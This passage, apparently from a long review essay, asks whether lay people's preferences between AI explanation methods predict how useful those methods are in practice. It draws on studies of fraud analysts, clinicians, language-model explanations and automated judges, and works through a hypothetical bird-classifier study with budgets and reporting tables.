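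In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review such orders in three stages. The analysts first saw only the data about each order, then the data and the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). All three methods' explanations used the same format, listing the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that lowered it in green and those that raised it in red.

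Half of the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, but only 51% of the time when they also saw the score. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%. None of these improvements over the score alone was statistically significant, although the explanations seemed to recover most of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score.

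Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. Their team included several of the earlier researchers, and they used the same retailer, model, analysts and explanation methods, with orders that the analysts had not seen before. They made four main changes:

- Fraud made up 15% of the orders, as it does in the analysts' real work.
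- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition had 500 orders, instead of 200 or 300.
- Two added conditions showed placebo explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an IP address.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. By their estimates, approving a legitimate order of $100 is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer will probably spend another $300 in later years. Rejecting it loses $80 on average, since there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business. Approving a fraudulent order of $100 costs $300 in lost goods, fees and the further fraud it encourages. The share of possible revenue that the analysts lose is then

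$$\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{legitimate, rejected}} + 3\,V_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where each $V$ is the total value of the orders of that kind. An analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would lose about 13% of possible revenue if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value. The analysts lost between 9% and 12%.

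| The analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds per order, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per order, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| SHAP as well | 60% | 46 | 82% | 9.7% | 67 |
| TreeInterpreter as well | 57% | 43 | 81% | 10.0% | 66 |
| LIME as well | 59% | 50 | 83% | 11.6% | 58 |
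| Random features as well | – | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Irrelevant features as well | – | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the second study, the score improved accuracy instead of harming it. None of the explanations significantly reduced the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Part of that delay was assumed, because the researchers added ten minutes for every order an analyst passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds for SHAP.

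The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with the explanations. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of orders when they saw only the score, and for 27% to 36% when they also saw a real explanation. They rated the available information as high quality for 54% of orders with the score alone and for 60% to 68% with explanations. Most of these increases were statistically significant.

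The analysts rated the information much lower when the explanation was a placebo that listed random or irrelevant features, yet they lost about the same share of revenue as they did with a sensible explanation. In a forced choice between SHAP and random features, they would probably have preferred SHAP by a wide margin, but the retailer would have gained nothing measurable from using SHAP instead.

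However, the lack of a significant gain does not show that there was no gain. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. The standard error of such a difference is about 8 percentage points, so the study was too small to tell whether the drop was due to chance or a fairly serious loss of vigilance.

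### How the same analysts rated LIME

Analysts in the first fraud study liked LIME least, and rated it significantly lower than SHAP and TreeInterpreter for helping them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations were too repetitive. The explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and the most common feature appeared in 90% of them. TreeInterpreter's explanations used 107 features, and the most common appeared in 45%.

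In the second study, the analysts were sure of their decision for 36% of orders with LIME, compared with 33% with TreeInterpreter and 27% with SHAP. They also rated the quality of information highest with LIME. LIME also had the highest revenue loss, 11.6%, but its difference from the other methods was not significant.

The analysts' ratings fit their decision times. Of the three methods, LIME led to the slowest decisions in the first study, where analysts liked it least, and the fastest in the second, where they liked it most. The ratings may partly reflect how smoothly the work went, but with only three methods and two studies, the pattern may be a coincidence.

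The analysts also answered different questions in the two studies. In the first, they were asked whether an explanation was useful and complete, and whether it saved time. In the second, they were asked about their confidence and the information they had, so that the answers would be comparable across all conditions. The order of the conditions is another problem, because in the second study the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, and by then they may have become better at ignoring explanations. With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't usefully vary the order between them.

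Those three analysts were all the staff the retailer had available for the task. Suh and colleagues came across a number of papers with only two or three domain experts. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned orders to the conditions at random, which allows a fair comparison for these analysts, but three people are too few to show how analysts in general would respond.

The interviews after the second study suggest that analysts can differ greatly in how they use explanations. One analyst stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. Another read each explanation and checked it against the data. The analysts also had far fewer orders to review in the time than they would at work, and at least some of them may have checked the explanations more carefully than usual. Even in a study with real analysts and real orders, people can therefore pay more attention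 to explanations than they would in their jobs.

Neither fraud study included a lay preference test, so nobody knows whether crowd workers would choose LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, or whether their choice would matter to the retailer. The studies do show that the three methods may not differ in usefulness, in which case lay preferences couldn't predict which one works best.

### Doctors who read scans

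Medical studies show a similar gap between what clinicians say about explanations and what the explanations add. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps made with SmoothGrad. The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point improvement from the maps was not. The neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to the improvements.

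According to the same review, 97 clinicians in another study rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust. That study was only a survey, so it can't show whether the maps would have helped the clinicians read scans better. The two studies can't be compared directly because they involved different people and methods. But a hospital that had only the survey couldn't know whether its own result would resemble that of the neurosurgeons.

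Without the comparison with the prediction alone, the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% would look like evidence for saliency maps. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known 2018 study for lacking this comparison. In that study, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better with an AI that gave SHAP explanations than without it, but no condition showed them the AI's prediction without the explanation.

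Researchers can recruit larger groups of experts than these when the task can be done on a screen. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of written cases with images. They saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with the reasoning behind it. A preference test with the same three formats would have taken little effort by comparison.

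### Language models and readers who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 lay people to judge whether a language model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

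Each participant saw one of five displays:

| Shown with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |

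Participants found the full reasoning and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Yet the full reasoning was one of the two displays with which people judged the answers most accurately, so its low ratings would have been a poor reason for a developer to drop it.

The two displays with 60% accuracy had different effects. The full reasoning made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, while the arguments for and against helped people judge both right and wrong answers. A bank or hospital that worried mainly about wrong answers would prefer the second display. But only 25 people saw each display, and each made eight judgments, so chance could account for differences of this size. This is too little evidence for Palod and colleagues' claim that only the two-sided arguments truly help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

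Some studies find partial agreement between preference and performance. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants preferred an AI agent's explanations in words to feature-importance maps, and also performed better with words. They liked decision trees least and took longest to use them, but made significantly fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with either alternative. Trees may therefore still be the right choice when a user needs to notice quickly that something has gone wrong.

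### Training on preferences and training on decisions

Developers can also use preferences to improve explanations, by training an AI to produce the kind people prefer. If preference is a good guide to usefulness, the AI's explanations should then be useful. Shu and colleagues tested this with a task in which people read short social media posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written them.

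With each post, participants saw hints about features to look for, but no verdict. The researchers used several methods to train a language model to write the hints. One version learned from an AI judge that picked the better hint in each pair. Another learned from human decisions. The researchers used 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers to train a program that predicts how people will respond to a given post and hint. They then rewarded the language model according to the predicted chance that its hints would lead people to the right answer.

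The researchers randomly assigned 693 new participants to hints from different versions. After allowing for differences between people and posts, they estimated the following accuracy:

| Hints trained on | Correct decisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 47.5% to 54.5% |
| Simulated human decisions | 55.1% | 50.9% to 59.2% |
| Real human decisions | 63.7% | 60.4% to 66.8% |

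People who used the preferred hints did no better than chance. Shu and colleagues found a likely reason. Even for AI-written posts, the judge chose hints that suggested a human author more than 83% of the time. For example, one AI-written post described its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint could point out the informal words, which make the post seem human, or the neat balance of the two feelings, which makes it seem artificial. Both observations are reasonable, but only the second helps the reader recognize that an AI wrote the post.

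This is strong evidence that training on actual decisions can produce better explanations than training on a judge's preferences. It is weaker evidence about forced choice, because the judge was an AI and people might have chosen different hints. The hints also described the post rather than a model's reasons for a decision, and they may have worked partly by revealing what the model thought the answer was. The experiment had no group without hints, so it can't show how much even the best hints helped.

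### When ratings and performance agreed

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, found a case in which people's opinions were a good guide. They asked 50 people to write instructions for finding treasure on 24 maps, for a partner who could see only the area nearby. They then used a computer to simulate how well somebody would do with each set of instructions, and used the scores to select a good, a medium and a bad set for each map.

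Another 50 people rated how helpful the selected messages were, and 150 others used them to find the treasure. From one grade to the next, the average rating rose by about 18 points and the average path became about 3.7 steps shorter. Raters gave low ratings to messages that only said where the treasure was, such as in the top-left corner, and much higher ratings to messages that said how to get there. These directions did help, as people who had them took an average of 25 steps, compared with 34 for people without them.

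So lay people can sometimes tell in advance which explanation will help somebody else. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The raters had the map in front of them, so they could check whether a message led to the treasure, whereas someone comparing two saliency maps can't see the model's workings in the same way. The raters also knew exactly what the messages were for, and the researchers had deliberately selected messages of very different quality. The messages were directions written by people, and no machine learning model was involved.

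Even here, ratings did not always match performance. Better messages received higher ratings on all kinds of map, but the number of steps they saved varied a good deal. A clear description of the route helps less when most wrong turns are easy to correct.

The treasure hunt suggests that a preference may predict performance when judges can see what the explanation is meant to achieve and can check whether it would succeed. The food experiments met the first condition but not fully the second, because participants in the decision task didn't know the correct answers. This is only a guess from two quite different studies, but it would explain how both results can be right.

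### The experiment that nobody seems to have done

A direct test would compare a set of explanations in a context-free forced-choice experiment with lay people, then measure how well the intended users do their real work with each explanation. No published study seems to have done this, although the literature is large enough that one could have gone unnoticed.

In *Explainable agency* (2024), crowd workers played the role of an analyst making a critical decision and rated two explanations that a reasoning system had presented together. Five people with a defence background then rated explanations in the study's maritime scenarios. The ratings allow a rough comparison of lay and specialist opinions, but they don't show whether an analyst would make a better decision with the explanations.

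One direct test would not be enough either, because with two explanations, the forced-choice winner would also do better in real work half the time by luck. Luck alone would make the winners agree in five out of five independent tests only about 3% of the time. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several pairs of explanations, and in more than one kind of work, to learn how often the preferred explanation is also the more useful one. The two fraud studies used the same three analysts and the same methods but produced different results on whether showing the model's score helps.

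## How can a forced-choice study be made more informative for an application?

A team that has to choose an explanation before that research is done can still run a forced-choice study, provided it uses the result to decide what to test next, not what to adopt. One plan is to have lay people compare all the candidates, test the ones they prefer on a task with correct answers, and give the best one or two to the intended users to try in their own work.

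### A budget for eight maps

Suppose the bird team has $5,000 and eight kinds of map, A to H, all accurate about the classifier. The users are the ornithologists from the bird count, who spend six seconds on each photograph and charge $75 an hour. One in ten photographs has a wrong label. If the ornithologists catch 49% of these errors with one map and 56% with another, the team needs about 800 wrong labels per map to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 8,000 photographs, 13 hours and $1,000 per map. Testing all eight maps this way, plus a condition with no map, would cost $9,000.

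Lay people cost far less. Kim, Meister and colleagues, in *HIVE* (2022), report that one of their studies cost $70 for 50 participants. At similar rates, the team could spend its money like this:

| Step | Participants | Maps tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay comparison | 200 lay people, who each compare all 28 pairs | 8 | $300 |
| Task with correct answers | 840 lay people in seven groups | 5, plus a placebo and no map | $1,680 |
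| Trial | Ornithologists, for 40 hours | 2, plus no map | $3,000 |

The weak point is the $300 step, because the later steps can't recover a map that the lay participants have eliminated. Suppose these are the results, with a last column that the team would not know:

| Map | Share of lay choices won | Errors ornithologists would catch, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 49 |
| B | 56% | 56 |
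| C | 55% | 50 |
| D | 53% | 47 |
| E | 52% | 52 |
| F | 46% | 51 |
| G | 38% | 65 |
| H | 36% | 44 |

Map G colours only the mark that separates the species from its nearest look-alike, such as a wing bar. Lay people find it bare, so the team drops it along with F and H. Even if every later step goes well, the team adopts B, and the ornithologists miss nine errors in every hundred that they would have caught with G.

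The team discarded unpopular maps when it only had grounds to discard illegible ones. It could instead ask the lay participants what each map marks, and drop a map only if most of them can't say. G would pass easily. If only H failed, seven maps would go forward, and the groups in the next step would shrink from 120 people to 93 for the same money. The team could also send one rejected map forward at random. Over several projects, this would show how often the lay comparison rejects a good map.

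At these prices, the team might do better without any screening. Spending the whole $5,000 on ornithologists would give it about 440 wrong labels per map and a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the difference between two maps. The team would almost certainly detect G's 9-point lead. This calculation assumes independent errors, which is optimistic for either plan. If the experts cost ten times as much, the team would have only 44 wrong labels per map and a standard error of about 10 points, so it would probably need screening.

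A computer program can do part of the screening. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a program on the same information that a participant would see, and measured how often it answered the participant's question correctly. One task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose. After 1,000 training examples, the program was right 99.7% of the time with LIME's explanations and 64.9% with SHAP's. This makes sense, because a positive SHAP score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output. This method can show that an explanation lacks the information a task requires, even if people like the explanation. It doesn't test whether people can read the explanation, and Chen and colleagues intend it to prepare for human studies, not replace them.

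### Choices with a correct answer

*HIVE* is a good model for the middle step. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, each for a different species the classifier had considered, and had to pick the explanation for the correct species. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds. Guessing would have given 25% accuracy. In a separate task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

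The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three models that produce explanations as part of their computation. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with stored patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree makes such comparisons in a series of yes-or-no steps.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
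|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species out of four, when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct species out of four, when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Believed a wrong prediction after seeing its explanation | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

Grad-CAM did best by a wide margin when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, participants using it did about as well as they would have by guessing. A study that included only correct predictions would not have shown this. Comparisons between the other methods are less reliable, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify the more complicated explanations in different ways. For example, participants using ProtoTree made only the last two decisions in the tree.

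Participants still valued explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. A forced-choice study could likewise tell participants how well they did with each explanation before asking which one they prefer.

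Kim and colleagues say that their setup is still far from real use, and that an ideal study would ask how bird experts choose between methods. For example, real users would normally see the species name. A task can also have correct answers but be a poor match for the application, as the food experiments showed, so the team should score a task close to the ornithologists' work, such as spotting wrong labels.

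### Bringing the choice closer to the work

Some improvements need only a few changes to the forced choice. The easiest is to name a user, a decision and a consequence. The bird team could tell participants that an ornithologist is checking labels for a survey, has six seconds for each, and may cause a protected species to lose its habitat by accepting a wrong one. This takes a paragraph of instructions, but the result then applies to fewer applications, and lay people still have to imagine doing the work.

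Participants could also use each map alone before they compare the two. Thirty people would start with ten photographs that show only A's maps, and the other thirty with ten that show only B's. Everyone would then switch, and see the pairs last. Participants make their judgments in the first block before any comparison can influence them, so the team can check whether the preference holds when people see one map at a time. The session would take about twice as long.

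To learn more about how each map performs on errors, the team could use 20 wrong labels out of 40 and weight the results from the two halves to match the error rate in the application. But people behave differently when errors are common. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the same analysts made worse decisions in the earlier study because its fraud rate was artificially high and they expected less fraud.

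A study can include a placebo, such as a map that belongs to another photograph, as a baseline. If B barely beats the placebo, A's win over B is little evidence that A is good. Beating the placebo is also little evidence that an explanation is useful, since the fraud analysts rated placebo explanations poorly but lost no more revenue with them. Adding a placebo triples the number of choices the study needs, because there are now three pairs to compare instead of one, and the team should tell participants afterwards what they saw.

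The study can also ask a question closer to a decision. Participants could accept or reject the label without a map, then see both maps and say which one, if either, would change their answer. The team then has to check whether each change is an improvement. Suppose participants say B would change their answer for 90 photographs, 50 for the better and 40 for the worse, while A would change it for only 40, 30 for the better and 10 for the worse. A is more useful because its net gain is 20, compared with 10 for B. People may predict their own reactions badly, though, so some participants should see only one map and then decide again.

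Finally, six ornithologists could do the same comparisons as the lay participants. If experts vary as much as the lay participants in the earlier calculations, differences between people alone would give their win rate a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a 60% preference for A from a 52% one, but if lay participants choose A 60% of the time and the ornithologists only 35%, the team has good reason to distrust the lay result. The experts' time would cost perhaps $100, so the main difficulty would probably be finding them.

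### Checking whether preference predicts performance

These changes make a forced choice more relevant, but nobody knows by how much. To find out, researchers would have to test many explanation methods in several applications, measuring how often people prefer each method and how well the intended users perform with it. They could then check whether the preferences predict the performance. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes the same kind of check for automatic measures, by comparing their ranking of methods with a ranking based on users' accuracy.

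The number of methods matters a great deal. With six methods, a rank correlation between preference and performance has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 methods, about 0.45 is enough. Adding participants doesn't change these thresholds, although it does make the measurements less noisy, and noise hides real relationships:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{preference}} \times R_{\text{performance}}}$$

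Each $R$ is a reliability, which is 1 for a measurement without random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for preference and 0.4 for performance, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.48. Small trials with experts have low reliability, so a weak observed correlation wouldn't prove that preference is useless.

The choice of methods can also inflate the correlation. If half of the explanations are gibberish, people will dislike them and perform badly with them, and the correlation will look strong. But a team choosing between two reasonable maps needs to know whether preference predicts performance among reasonable explanations. The most convincing test would be to fit the relationship in some applications and use it to predict the results in a held-out one.

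### The matrix of tasks and methods

The performance half of this data is the table of tasks and methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined. They hoped to use it to find a few hidden dimensions that explain which methods suit which tasks, much as a film service predicts ratings from a few dimensions of taste. In the simplest version, after subtracting each task's average, the performance of method $m$ on task $t$ is

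$$M_{tm} \approx a_t b_m$$

If $a_t$ is positive for every task, the methods rank in the same order on all of them. If the order differs between tasks, describing the table requires more dimensions or a negative $a_t$ for some tasks.

Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the table to be expensive to fill, because every cell requires a test in a real application. They suggested using cheaper studies with simplified tasks to test guesses about the dimensions, such as time pressure or the number of items in an explanation. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, filled a large table with 17 methods and 20 measures, but the measures are formulas, not tasks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that there is little guidance on which method suits which problem.

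The human results that Chen and colleagues collected to check their program may be the closest to a filled corner. They recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers per condition for two tasks. One was the question about raising a feature. The other was to detect whether someone had damaged a model's training data by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. The researchers tested LIME, SHAP and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can serve as its own explanation.

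| Correct answers | LIME | SHAP | Additive model | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would raising this feature raise the output? | 69% | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| Is the training data damaged? | 48% | 67% | 64% | 41% |

LIME leads SHAP by 28 points on one task and trails it by 19 on the other, and both differences are statistically significant. No single ranking of the two methods, including one based on lay preferences, can therefore be right for both tasks. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from lay workers on two tasks and doesn't include which explanations they preferred.

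### Automated judges

Some researchers want to replace the human judges. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASTA, a set of human judgments and a program that predicts them. The judgments are ratings on a five-point scale, not choices between pairs. Twenty-four people gave about 633,000 ratings, covering 20 explanation methods and six questions. The researchers trained the program to predict the most common rating for an explanation, and tested it on images and methods that were not in its training data.

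The best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings of whether an explanation matched how they would have explained the label. The correlation was only 0.25 for ratings of whether the explanation was easy to understand, which is what a lay comparison is best suited to measure. A single annotator's ratings had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72, respectively, with the most common answers to these questions, although both figures are probably a little too high because the annotator's own rating helps determine the most common answer.

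Even a perfect scoring program would only predict which explanations people prefer. Suppose preference correlates with usefulness at 0.4, and the program's scores correlate with preference at 0.5. If the scores are related to usefulness only through preference, their correlation with it is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Better training could raise this to at most 0.4.

Optimising for the score can make matters worse. Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, a method that covers parts of an image at random and looks for masks that keep the classifier's score high. They rated each mask by

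$$\lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{class}}$$

where $S_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's score and $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ the predicted human rating. In one example, moving from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$ raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to mark regions that the researchers describe as hallucinated. In a second example, faithfulness hardly changed, and milder uses of the score seem safer. When the researchers only used it to pick among existing methods for each image, average faithfulness rose slightly.

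Language models can act as judges without special training. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) replaced the participants in an earlier study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but their agreement with people depended on the model and its settings. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 take the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate five explanation methods. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of 48 people, who all judged explanations of a single case about customers leaving a telephone company.

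GPT-5.4 also rated how faithful the explanations were. For LIME and SHAP, these ratings barely correlated (−0.13) with the results of a test that removes the most important features and measures the change in the model's output. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, so the ratings may partly reflect text about SHAP in GPT-5.4's training data. Fleischhauer and colleagues don't regard the ratings as a direct substitute for human ones. Researchers could sensibly use GPT-5.4's ratings to find confusing layouts before paying for participants.

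### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result is relevant to their application only if the researchers describe the comparison in enough detail. For the bird study, with the invented results used so far, a short statement could look like this:

| | Bird study |
|---|---|
| Judges | 60 lay participants, with no training in ornithology or machine learning |
| Question | "Which picture makes it clearer to you why the computer gave this label?" |
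| Inputs | 20 photographs drawn at random, 4 of them with wrong labels, from one classifier |
| Conditions | Two maps side by side, no time limit, no stated use |
| Result | A won 55% of choices: 60% for correct labels and 35% for wrong ones |
| Uncertainty | About 47% to 63% overall, if people and photographs vary as assumed earlier |
| Claim | Lay people may find A's maps slightly clearer on photographs like these, but the study is too small to be sure |

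Doshi-Velez and Kim would also have the study report the features of its task and explanations that might matter elsewhere, such as whether the question concerns one prediction or the whole model, and how many items each explanation contains. A reader who works with nest cameras or loan applications can then see which conditions differ from their own.

Before accepting that A helps ornithologists, Amarasinghe and colleagues would require a real task with a measure that reflects the task's goals, real data, the people who normally do the work, and a design that can isolate what the explanation adds. The bird study's 1,200 choices meet none of these requirements, except perhaps the one for real data, if the photographs came from the bird count.
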